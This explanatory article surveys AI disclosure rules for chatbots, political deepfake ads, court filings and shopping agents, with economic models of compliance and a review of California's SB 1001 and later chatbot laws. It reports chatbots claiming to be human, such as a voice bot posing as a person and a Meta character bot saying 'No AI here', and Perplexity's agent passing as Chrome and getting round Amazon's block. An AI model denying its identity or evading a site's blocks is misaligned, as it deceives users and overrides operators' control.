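# Rules that require disclosure of AI: bots, political ads, court filings and agents

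## Four kinds of rule that require AI to be disclosed

An AI disclosure rule requires someone to state that artificial intelligence was involved in a message, a document or an action. Legislatures, judges, social media platforms and website owners all write such rules, and most of the rules are recent. California and Texas enacted laws on AI-made election fakes in 2019, and most of the other American states that now have such laws followed in 2024 or later, according to *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). The European Union's duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system has applied only since 2 August 2026. The four main settings for disclosure rules are conversations with bots, political advertising, court filings, and tasks that AI agents carry out online.

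A bot is an online account or interface whose messages come from software. A company that offers one to the public in the EU, for example to handle complaints, must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI by the time the exchange begins. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), suggests a banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system", or a first message in which the chatbot introduces itself as one. This is not required where it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person that the bot is AI.

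New York requires political communications that contain deepfakes to carry a label, which is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered the content. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image or recording of someone doing or saying what they never did. The campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor in 2026, apparently ignored this rule when it released a 43-second video in which AI-generated versions of the incumbent, Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a park and have a conversation that makes both look bad. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, found small text naming the campaign as the sponsor but no mention of AI. The state Democratic Party had already complained to the Board of Elections in August about Blakeman's AI ads.

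*Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) requires every filing in cases before Judge Nina Wang, of the federal court in Colorado, to include a signed certification stating whether the signers used generative AI. If they did, they must also certify that a human checked the AI-drafted language and that the cited cases exist. Judge Wang may strike a filing that lacks the certification, and the party may then file again.

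The fourth example comes from online shopping. An AI agent is a system that acts for someone, for instance by browsing or buying, with little step-by-step supervision. Perplexity, an AI company, offers one inside its Comet web browser, and customers have used it to shop on Amazon. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome and demanded that the agent identify itself, as Amazon's conditions of use require. The agent would do this through a user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to a site to identify itself. Perplexity declined and told an appeals court that its agent acts no differently from a person visiting the site with a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

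| | Bots | Political ads | Court filings | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder (who must disclose) | The company that builds or runs the bot | The campaign, committee or sponsor behind the ad | The lawyer or self-represented party who signs | The company that builds the agent, or the user who sends it |
| Trigger (what brings the duty into force) | A person exchanges messages with software and could take it for a human | AI made or altered a realistic depiction, usually of a candidate | Use of AI in preparing the document; before some judges, the mere act of filing | The agent enters a website or contacts a person |
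| Recipient | The person in the conversation | Voters who see or hear the ad | The judge, and the opposing party | The website's operator, or the person contacted |
| Form of disclosure | Notice at the start, sometimes with reminders | Label on screen or in the audio | Signed certification | Identifying string or credential; a statement in the message |
| Enforcer | Regulators and public prosecutors; in places, users who sue | Election authorities, prosecutors, depicted candidates, platforms | The judge | Mostly the website, by blocking or suing; regulators where a law reaches agents |

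The bottom row matters because enforcement differs between these rules. A judge who receives a filing can enforce the rule personally, in the same case, within days. A voter who sees an unlabelled ad usually cannot do anything about it. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that in most American states with deepfake laws the candidate shown in the ad has to sue, while California lets anyone sue and Maryland leaves enforcement to the state alone. For agents, the website's operator writes the rule, receives the disclosure and enforces the rule, and may want the disclosure so that it can turn the agent away.

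That last arrangement is also the least settled in law. In March 2026 a trial court barred Perplexity's agent from customers' Amazon accounts under anti-hacking statutes, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a private contract, so Amazon can still demand that agents identify themselves, but on narrower legal grounds.

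### What disclosure is for

Lawmakers and judges have several purposes in mind when they write these rules, and the purposes come apart in practice.

One aim is to respect a person's right to know whom, or what, they are dealing with. Someone who takes a complaint to a customer-service chat may not care that software answers, but they should be able to decide that for themselves. The Commission's guidelines accordingly link disclosure to autonomy and human dignity. Disclosure would fully achieve this aim even if every user read the notice and carried on exactly as before.

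Preventing deception is a different aim from honouring a right to know, because it concerns what people end up believing. *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (ABC7 New York, 2026) reports that Blakeman called his ads humorous and a spokesman for Hochul's campaign called them "straight up lying". If every viewer gets the joke, a label has little deception to prevent, but voters still have the same claim to be told that AI was used. If the ads carry a large label and viewers still think worse of Hochul because of words she never spoke, the campaign has honoured their right to know and misled them anyway. The second case is plausible, since the philosopher Cailin O'Connor holds that such ads can work even on viewers who know they are fake, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). That is one scholar's judgement, and experiments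 are needed to show how often it holds.

Disclosure can also prompt people to check what AI produces. The Commission wants chatbot users to know they are talking to AI partly so that they do not over-rely on its answers. Courts also use disclosure this way, but mainly to prompt the person who makes it. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a federal judge in Orlando explains that AI makes bad filings easy to write, while the court must spend public money finding out that a cited case does not exist. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, anyone who signs a filing already vouches, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. The judge says the order is meant to make filers face that obligation. It permits two certifications,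 one for filings made with AI and one for filings made without it. Both include a reminder about reading the cited cases, and the filer signs under penalty of perjury. The order could fully achieve its purpose even if the judge treated AI-assisted briefs like any others.

The remaining aim is to let people trace what an AI produces or does to a responsible person. Signers of Florida's form for AI-assisted filings accept responsibility for the contents even if somebody else prepared them. The Commission similarly asks agents that deal with people to reveal that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. Blakeman's video did well on this aim but badly on the right to know, because viewers could read who had paid for it but not that the two politicians were synthetic.

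Anyone who asks whether a disclosure rule works therefore has to add "at what?"

### Bans, duties to check, and marks for machines

Three other kinds of rule often appear in the same statutes and orders, and evidence about one of them can be mistaken for evidence about disclosure.

A disclosure rule allows content or conduct that a ban would prohibit, as long as it carries a notice. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, and 28 of them required disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association. In many of those states, a fabricated ad can stay on the air if it carries the warning. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even if they are labelled. Some judges also ban AI use. In *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, Boyko forbids lawyers and parties in an Ohio federal court to use AI in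 preparing any filing, apart from search engines, and requires them to tell the court immediately if they discover that someone did. Disclosing AI use under such a ban means admitting a violation, so people have little encouragement to disclose it.

Lawyers had a duty to verify the accuracy of their filings before AI disclosure rules existed, and it applies whether software or an associate wrote the draft. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit appeals court proposed that lawyers certify either that they had used no AI or that a human had reviewed whatever it generated. Many lawyers replied that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court dropped the idea in June 2024, according to the UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). Their objection is a good argument against requiring lawyers to certify that they checked the draft,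 but not against requiring them to disclose AI use, since the duty to be accurate has never obliged a lawyer to tell a judge which software wrote the first draft. A lawyer can also meet one duty and breach the other. One lawyer may truthfully report using ChatGPT and still submit a fabricated citation, a reference to a decision that does not exist, while another checks every case but does not disclose the AI.

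Some rules require marks that software can read. Provenance metadata is signed data attached to a file that records how someone made and edited it, and a watermark is a hidden signal in AI output that a program can recognise later. EU law requires companies that provide generative AI to mark output in a machine-readable way, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems placed on the market before 2 August. Whoever uses the system professionally has a separate duty to label deepfakes. The European Commission explains in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* that the embedded mark does not satisfy this duty, because people must be able to perceive the label without special tools. Metadata informs voters only if a platform or program reads it and displays a notice.

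### From duty to changed behaviour

For a rule to change what its audience does, six things have to go right in turn:

1. The duty applies to the case.
2. The duty-holder knows that it applies.
3. The duty-holder discloses.
4. The recipient notices the disclosure.
5. The recipient understands it.
6. The recipient acts differently.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds four times in five when the steps before it have succeeded. A disclosure then appears in 51 per cent of the cases that the rule's makers had in mind (0.8 cubed). The recipient notices and understands it in 33 per cent, and behaves differently in 26 per cent. A rule can therefore work fairly well at every step and still usually fail to change conduct. But some aims need fewer steps. A truthful disclosure by the duty-holder is enough to create a trail to a responsible person, and the right to know is satisfied once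 the recipient understands the disclosure. Only aims that depend on an audience's conduct need all six steps. Court certifications can work sooner, because the filer can start checking citations at step three.

Whether a disclosure duty applies can depend on exemptions for satire or on how a statute defines a chatbot. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty may fall under the new American laws on companion chatbots, which are meant for software that sustains a social or emotional relationship with its user. Such a company may well not know that these laws apply to it. In court filings, an instruction to disclose any "use of AI" might cover nearly every lawyer, because legal databases have used AI to order search results for decades. The Florida order exempts traditional legal research and search engines and requires filers to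 disclose in any other case of doubt. But the exemption is hard to apply now that search engines show AI-written answers above their links.

Whether someone who knows of the duty discloses depends largely on what they stand to lose by doing so. The wording and placement of the notice then determine whether people see and understand it. The Commission regards a line buried in the terms and conditions as insufficient on its own, along with a vague reference to an "assistant" or a remark that the service "uses LLMs", which does not inform an ordinary user. It also worries about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere. It therefore favours one prominent notice in most situations, with reminders where the risk is higher, as with companion chatbots or financial advice. More notices should help at step four, up to the point where people start ignoring them.

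No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Statutes and constitutional rulings bear on whether a duty exists. Courts have thrown out deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, while Judge Wang rejected a litigant's claim that the Colorado order unlawfully compels speech (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, 2026). Enforcement records, including the excuses people offer in them, give some idea of whether the people bound by a rule knew about it. Counts of labels and certifications bear on the third step. Experiments on audiences bear on the last three steps, but an experimenter who shows participants a label has assumed the first three, and sometimes the fourth as well. A label can therefore have a strong effect in the laboratory even if almost nobody obeys the rule that requires it.

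Counts are also weak because undisclosed AI is hard to see. Palk, in *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, asks parties in an Oklahoma federal court to disclose only if they used generative AI, so a filing with no statement could come from a lawyer who used none or from one who broke the rule. Under Judge Wang's order, a missing certificate is itself a breach that a clerk could spot, although a false certificate would still get past. Counting any other breach depends on detecting AI from outside, through watermarks, detection software or the recipient's own technical staff. Amazon's experience suggests that such detection can be unreliable. Amazon alleged in court that it could not tell Comet's activity from a human customer's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Yet by Kaba's account, Amazon had spotted the agent in August 2025 and blocked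 it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the block.

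## Incentives to disclose or to stay silent

People who know that a disclosure rule applies to them still decide whether to obey it. The standard economic account of such decisions comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives, and that most offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives.

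To apply this to disclosure, let p be the chance that someone catches and penalises a silent duty-holder, F the penalty, and c the cost of disclosing. Silence costs p × F on average, and disclosure costs c for certain. A self-interested duty-holder therefore discloses only when

p × F > c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign expects a label on its ad to cost it the equivalent of $5,000 in lost votes and donations. If the fine for leaving the label off is $10,000, the campaign is better off adding it only if the chance of being caught is above one half. If the fine is $1,000, paying it is cheaper than labelling even if the authorities catch every offender.

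Lawmakers can change the result by charging the fine for each airing. If the ad runs 200 times, a fine of $1,000 per airing comes to $200,000, and the campaign should add the label once p passes 2.5 per cent. If a label does more damage the more often the ad runs, the difference grows with the number of airings. The table assumes damage of $25 per airing, which is again $5,000 at 200 airings, and shows how high p must be for labelling to cost less than staying silent.

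| Airings | Cost of labelling | Flat $1,000 fine | Flat $10,000 fine | $1,000 per airing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,500 | Never enough | Above 25% | Above 2.5% |
| 200 | $5,000 | Never enough | Above 50% | Above 2.5% |
| 400 | $10,000 | Never enough | Never enough | Above 2.5% |

A flat fine is thus weakest against the ads that reach the most people.

It is easy to overestimate p, because several things have to happen before anyone pays a fine. If half of all unlabelled AI ads are noticed, half of those lead to a complaint, and the authority proves and punishes 40 per cent of the complaints, then p is 10 per cent. The fine would then have to exceed $50,000 to outweigh the $5,000 cost of a label. But F can be larger than the fine. If press coverage of an exposed fake costs the campaign another $6,000, the $1,000 fine, which is too small to deter on its own, becomes a $7,000 penalty.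 That outweighs the cost of the label when p is above 71 per cent.

The inequality is exact only for someone indifferent to risk. Becker's fuller version gives the expected utility of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms and U is the value the offender places on money. A 60 per cent chance of a $10,000 fine and a 6 per cent chance of a $100,000 fine both cost $6,000 on average, but a cautious campaign fears the larger fine more, while a risk-seeking one fears the likelier fine more. A candidate who is losing in the final week has little left to protect and may well be risk-seeking, especially if the fine will arrive after polling day. Better detection would deter such a candidate more than a bigger fine.

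The loss from disclosure, c, varies widely across the four kinds of rule. Campaigns risk losing votes, and companies with sales chatbots risk losing customers. A lawyer who discloses AI use may worry about what the judge or client will think. Experimenters have tried to measure this loss, called the disclosure penalty. If a website turns away an AI agent that identifies itself, c can be the whole value of the task.

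### Why silence should unravel, and why it doesn't here

There is an old argument in economics that disclosure rules should not matter much, because audiences can punish silence without help from the law. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with closed boxes that could hold zero to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie. A buyer who sees an unlabeled box reasons that a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three", so the box must be empty. By the same reasoning, a box marked "at least six" holds exactly six. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the true number.

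Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product. The buyer assumes the worst about any missing data, so the salesman reveals everything. Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure has no benefit where disclosure costs nothing, though he urged extreme caution about extending this to costly disclosure.

If voluntary disclosure worked this way for AI, a statute would be unnecessary. Campaigns with real footage would say so, campaigns that had only cleaned up the sound would say that, and viewers would assume any ad without a statement was entirely fabricated.

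The cost of disclosing weakens the argument less than one might expect. Say apples sell for $1 each and labelling a box costs $3. Sellers then leave boxes with six apples or fewer unlabelled. These boxes hold three apples on average and sell for $3, which is also what the seller of a six-apple box would have left after paying for a label. Sellers still label every box with more than six apples. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives the general condition: a cost stops full unravelling only if it is so large that some senders would do worse by disclosing than by letting the audience assume the worst.

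Two other assumptions do fail for AI, and they matter more. The first is that buyers can check favourable claims. Grossman's sellers make statements that a buyer can verify afterwards for free, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which no patient can verify. "We used no AI" is much closer to the doctor's claim. A campaign with fabricated footage can say it just as easily, so the statement does not distinguish the genuine ad and the unravelling never starts. Provenance metadata might give honest makers a claim that others can verify, if it survives ordinary handling of the file.

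The other assumption behind Milgrom's result is that buyers can detect when a seller is withholding information. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the economist Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers have no information, buyers cannot tell their silence from that of sellers with bad news, so some of the bad news stays hidden.

People who did not use AI have nothing to disclose, so they are silent too. If 30 of 100 political ads are made with AI and 10 of those 30 carry a label, then 20 of the 90 unlabelled ads used AI. A viewer should put the chance that an ad used AI at 30 per cent before checking for a label, and lower it to about 22 per cent on finding none. Silence should therefore make the viewer slightly less suspicious, whereas the theory predicts more suspicion.

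Audiences may also draw the wrong inference even when they have grounds for suspicion. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed evidence from markets such as healthcare and education and found that unravelling often does not occur. In an experiment, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traced this to consumers failing to draw the right conclusion when sellers withhold information.

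### The selection problem

Disclosing AI use carries a burden, while the expected penalty for staying silent (the chance of being caught times the penalty) is close to zero when enforcement is weak. A weakly enforced rule therefore burdens honest users of AI, while people who set out to deceive avoid it. Deceivers also have the most to gain from silence, because labeling a fabricated scene as AI-generated would defeat its purpose.

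Suppose that five of the 30 AI ads above are fakes meant to mislead, and that none of the five carries a label. All 10 labels are then on harmless ads. A voter who reads a label as a warning will distrust those 10 ads and be less wary of the unlabeled ones, which include all five fakes.

Academic authors also seem to have a reason to stay silent about AI use, even though many journals ask them to declare it. According to *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), admitting AI help brings immediate stigma, however good the work turns out to be, and scholars use AI widely but rarely disclose it. Vague phrases such as "minimal editorial support" also let authors satisfy a disclosure rule while revealing very little.

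Partial disclosure can even help a deceiver. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI credits on social media posts, raises the possibility that someone uploads a fully AI-generated image, admits only to removing a small object from it, and gains credibility from the admission. The researchers did not observe this, but they did find a creator who had ticked "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images, which may well have been carelessness.

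Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, use a mathematical model to study which creators would hide their use of AI on a platform that requires labels but detects AI imperfectly. In the model, viewers value labelled AI content at only a fraction of its quality, and the fraction varies by creator. Creators whose audiences discount AI content the most don't use AI, those whose audiences discount it the least use it openly, and those in between may use it and hide it.

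In their illustrative case, the platform classifies content correctly 60 per cent of the time and takes 30 per cent of revenue. Viewers who learn that a creator concealed the use of AI in a piece value it at 80 per cent of what they would have if it had been honestly labelled. Making a piece by hand costs half of the revenue it brings in. If AI content is also as good as human work and 60 per cent cheaper to make, their formulas imply that with no penalty 36 per cent of creators avoid AI, 41 per cent conceal it and 23 per cent disclose it. A penalty of about 17 per cent of the revenue from a human-made piece ends concealment. About half of the former concealers then disclose, and the rest give up AI.

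That is encouraging, but such a small penalty is enough to deter concealment only because Wu and colleagues assume that detection is better than chance and that exposed creators also lose their viewers' trust. Creators in the model can also go back to working by hand. A campaign that wants footage of a rival saying something she never said cannot film it, so without AI it would have to give up the ad. It therefore has a stronger reason to conceal its use of AI than those creators do.

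### What a weak rule can still do

Defenders of disclosure rules can answer that fear is not the only reason people obey the law. Becker's list of influences on offending includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and he expected a rise in "law-abidingness", for instance through education, to reduce offences. If M is the value a duty-holder places on obeying, the condition for disclosing becomes p × F + M > c. With a $1,000 fine and p at 10 per cent, the campaign in the first example labels its ad if obeying is worth more than $4,900 to it. A lawyer with a licence to protect, or a large company with a compliance department, probably has a much higher M than an anonymous account. But Becker assumed the effect of law-abidingness and did not measure it, and M may well fall when people see others breaking the rule.

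A second answer is that a rule protects honest firms from losing customers to competitors that stay silent, a loss that makes up part of c. If one shop's chatbot announces that it is software and a rival's does not, some customers may switch to the rival, but if both must announce it, neither loses much to the other. Dranove and Jin note that firms sometimes join together to disclose quality voluntarily, so that buyers' distrust does not ruin the whole market. A legal duty can achieve this without an agreement. Food labels are an encouraging precedent. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports that under voluntary nutrition labelling the makers of healthier products tend to disclose and the others often do not, whereas mandatory labels change what people buy. But the rule protects honest firms only while rivals comply, and compliance is harder to check for AI than for food, where a laboratory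 can measure the sugar in a biscuit.

Disclosure rules also add a charge against people whose deception is discovered. A prosecutor who cannot prove that a campaign meant to mislead voters may still be able to prove that AI made the video and that it carried no label. The Florida court order described earlier requires filers to sign under penalty of perjury, so a lawyer who knowingly lies about AI use commits a separate wrong, even if the citations are sound. This raises F for offenders who have already been caught, but it does not help anyone detect them.

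### Five conditions for an enforceable rule

A disclosure rule that has to work on unwilling people therefore needs five things.

1. **An observable trigger.** Someone other than the duty-holder must be able to discover that the duty arose, or p is close to zero. AI drafting in a well-written brief does not meet this condition, but the act of filing, which triggers Judge Wang's certificate, does. Deepfakes of candidates fall in between, because the person depicted knows that the event never happened, even if it takes an expert to prove how the video came about.

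2. **An identifiable duty-holder.** The penalty has to reach somebody, and that somebody has to be able to pay it. A signed filing meets this condition easily. An ad from an unregistered group may not, and neither may an agent whose traffic looks like an ordinary browser's.

3. **A complainant with a motive.** Dranove and Jin cite the argument that mandatory disclosure laws are hard to enact because the benefits are spread over millions of consumers while the costs fall on a few sellers. The same imbalance discourages complaints. A shopper who chats with undisclosed software for five minutes has little reason to write to a regulator, while a candidate in a fake video, an opposing lawyer or a website's operator has plenty. Platforms are less dependable. In the model by Wu and colleagues, once AI content becomes valuable enough, the platform earns most by setting the penalty for concealment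 at zero.

4. **A penalty above the gain.** More precisely, F must exceed c divided by p, so a rule with poor detection needs a penalty many times larger than the benefit of silence. There are limits to this. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict, and a ruinous fine for a missing caption is the sort of punishment they might balk at.

5. **A narrow scope.** Grossman described what goes wrong with broad duties, using the securities law that makes issuers of new stock disclose every material fact. Buyers who lose money can sue over any omission, so issuers disclose enormous amounts, much of it irrelevant, and the disclosures become too noisy to tell good sellers from bad. A rule covering every use of AI would probably go the same way, with spell-checkers and search tools filling the declarations. A narrow rule keeps c low for people with nothing to hide and makes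 a heavy penalty easier to defend. Its weakness is that it gives evaders a boundary to work around, like the uploader who admits to a small edit and leaves out the rest.

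## What bot and chatbot statutes require, and their enforcement record

California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), is the sort of narrow rule Grossman's argument favours. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* called it the first of its kind in the United States. It took effect on 1 July 2019, so prosecutors and consumers have had longer to use it than any other American bot law.

### SB 1001, element by element

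The central prohibition is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. A person breaks it only if all of the following are true:

1. The person uses a bot to communicate or interact online with someone in California.
2. The person intends to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity.
3. The purpose of misleading them is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
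4. The deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

Under SB 1001, an online account counts as a bot if it is automated and a person is behind none, or almost none, of what it does or posts, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to amend the law. An account whose messages are half written by staff is therefore probably not a bot, and it is unclear whether an account counts as one if an employee approves AI drafts with one click. The definition also fits telephone calls badly. In 2024, WIRED journalists tested a customer-service voice bot from Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office and easily got it to pose as human. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) cites the episode as a reason for a stronger law. SB 1001 would probably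 not have applied, since a phone call is not obviously an online account and the caller was selling nothing.

The prohibition applies to bots on small sites too, so a shop with 5,000 visitors a month can break the law with a bot on its own site. It uses the word "online", which covers any public-facing website or app. The threshold of 10 million monthly US visitors is part of the definition of a different term, "online platform". That term matters in a separate clause, which exempts companies that merely provide services to such platforms, such as web hosts, from any duty.

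The two requirements about deception narrow the law the most. A shop's chatbot might be called Emma, have a photograph of a smiling woman and correctly tell customers that their boots will arrive on Tuesday. The shop may well have wanted customers to think Emma was a person, but it has not deceived them about the content of any message. If Emma writes that she has worn the same boots for two winters, the content is false as well. The law therefore works much better against fake testimonials than against bots that only pretend to be human.

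Lawyers read the fourth element more broadly. Sampson and Van Eecke write in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that people have generally taken the reference to sales to include any customer-service bot. On that reading, Emma's delivery messages fall within the law's purpose, but the law still requires proof of deception. It doesn't cover a bot that poses as a lonely stranger and never asks for money or a vote.

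### A safe harbour instead of a duty

SB 1001 prohibits a particular sort of fraud, whereas most disclosure rules prohibit the failure to disclose. Disclosure is a defence under SB 1001, known as a safe harbour. A person who discloses that an account is a bot is not liable, as long as the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people who deal with the bot. A company that does not disclose its bot does not violate the statute if it deceives nobody about the content of its messages.

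A safe harbour appeals to cautious companies because a one-line banner removes a legal risk. A company that expects nobody to prove its intentions has much less reason to disclose. The safe harbour also leaves open whether a label at the top of a chat protects a company whose bot later denies being an AI. WIRED tested Meta's celebrity-styled chatbots, which carried the notice "Messages are generated by AI". When the journalists asked Max, a character based on the chef Roy Choi, whether it was an AI, the bot replied, "No AI here, just good ol' fashioned culinary love." Meta responded that it labels these chats at the outset and under the character's name. A court could find that enough, or could find that a notice the bot contradicts is not reasonably designed to inform anyone.

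Intent is hard to prove because the evidence is inside the company. An outsider sees a human name and a friendly tone, and the company can explain both as style. Generative AI makes intent harder to prove because a language model can generate a claim to be human without being instructed to. The best evidence would be an internal message or a written instruction to the model to deny being AI, but a prosecutor would usually have to open a case before seeing either.

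California's bot law has no penalty of its own. According to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, it creates no private right of action, though regulators and plaintiffs may try to sue under the state's unfair competition law. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation that way, which could come to $2.5 million if a court counted each of 1,000 deceived customers as a separate violation. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property and can recover only what the business took from them.

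But the unfair competition law already prohibits fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff needs to show only that the public is likely to be deceived. Anyone able to prove that a seller breached SB 1001 could have won more easily without it. SB 1001 should add most in elections, where consumer law is little help. Yet the unfair competition law applies to business practices, and a volunteer or a foreign agency running bots to sway a vote may not be engaged in one, so the election half of SB 1001 may have no working route to a penalty.

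### The record since 2019

A search of court records and attorneys general's announcements found no action under SB 1001. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis, which argues for strengthening the law, cites no case brought under it either. The law may still have been used, because warning letters and settlements before filing leave no public trace, and complaints in state trial courts are hard to search by statute. Some companies may also have labelled their bots because of the law, which court records would not show.

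In *Pandolfi v AviaGames 1st amended complaint* (2024), players allege that AviaGames, whose apps include Bingo Clash and Solitaire Clash, advertised cash contests against "real players" and filled them with bots. They quote an employee as saying of the reliance on robots that "this mode can't go public or be acquired". Undisclosed bots, money changing hands and evidence of what staff knew are close to what a claim under SB 1001 requires. Yet the players' unfair-competition count relies on gambling statutes and a contest law that penalises failures to disclose, rather than on section 17941, which is part of SB 1001. One plausible reason is that a bot playing bingo communicates no content that it could deceive someone about.

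A rival company has gone further than players have in challenging undisclosed bots. Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming* describes a jury verdict for Skillz, a games company, over its competitor Papaya's use of them. Skillz sued under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, and its case depended on internal evidence of how and when Papaya had deployed the bots. Unlike an individual player, Skillz had a large commercial loss and the money to force a competitor to produce documents.

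State attorneys general have also preferred general law. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) notes that undisclosed bots may lead to claims under state consumer-protection statutes even where no rule requires disclosure. On 14 October 2026, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under laws against unfair and deceptive practices, as Zweifel-Keegan reports, but they accuse it of marketing ChatGPT as safe, not of hiding that it is AI. On the same day, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, an AI character chat platform. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, but the filing is mainly about private data and children's safety. State attorneys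 general are evidently willing to pursue chatbot companies, but they have not focused on bot disclosure.

California's legislators tried to fix SB 1001 in 2025 with Assembly Bill 410, which would have replaced the intent-based offence with a general duty covering bots that a reasonable person could take for human. Anyone using such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure that it disclosed itself in its first message, answered truthfully when asked and did not otherwise mislead people about its identity. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation, less than the unfair competition law allows, but they could have proved a breach with a screenshot. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) that a clear penalty might bring cases that nobody would otherwise file, at a cost of roughly $10,500 for each eight-hour day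 in court.

The bill passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2 and had Microsoft's support. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that a disclosure duty on all bots, including harmless ones, would violate the First Amendment. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the Senate committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, which stopped it and left the 2018 wording in place.

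### Laws that do without intent

Other states have written rules that a prosecutor can enforce without knowing what a company was thinking.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, requires businesses that use generative AI to deal with consumers to disclose it when someone clearly asks whether they are talking to a human. This rule doesn't help people who suspect nothing, because they don't ask. People in state-licensed occupations must disclose prominently without being asked, but since 2025 only in high-risk exchanges, such as when the AI gives medical or financial advice on which a client may base an important decision. The state can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation. A safe harbour protects businesses from enforcement of these duties if their AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the exchange.

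Maine's 2025 law bars a business from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing that they are dealing with a human, unless it clearly notifies them. Unlike SB 1001, the law does not also require deception about the content of the conversation. A business using Emma and her photograph without that notice would probably violate it even if every word about the boots was true.

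New York's law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. This law's trigger is the easiest of any of these laws to observe, because an investigator can check compliance by using the chatbot for a few hours.

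SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law, requires a notice whenever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Users whom the operator knows to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours. The National Law Review reports that Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025 and that California was the first state to combine specific safety requirements for these products with a private right of action. Someone injured by a violation can claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. A user who was only misled may struggle to show an injury, so the most likely suits are those that involve more serious harm and include the missing notice as one claim among several. Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that also let individuals sue.

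| Law | When notice is due | Must intent be proved? | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 (2019) | Never as such; notice is a defence | Yes, about both identity and content | Prosecutors, or people who lost money, through the unfair competition law |
| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | When a consumer clearly asks; unprompted in high-risk licensed services | No | State officials |
| Maine (2025) | When a reasonable consumer could be misled | No | Mainly the attorney general, through the unfair trade practices law |
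| New York companions (2025) | At the start, then every three hours | No | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 (2026) | When a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | No | Injured users |
| EU Article 50(1) (2026) | By the first interaction, unless AI is obvious | No | National regulators |

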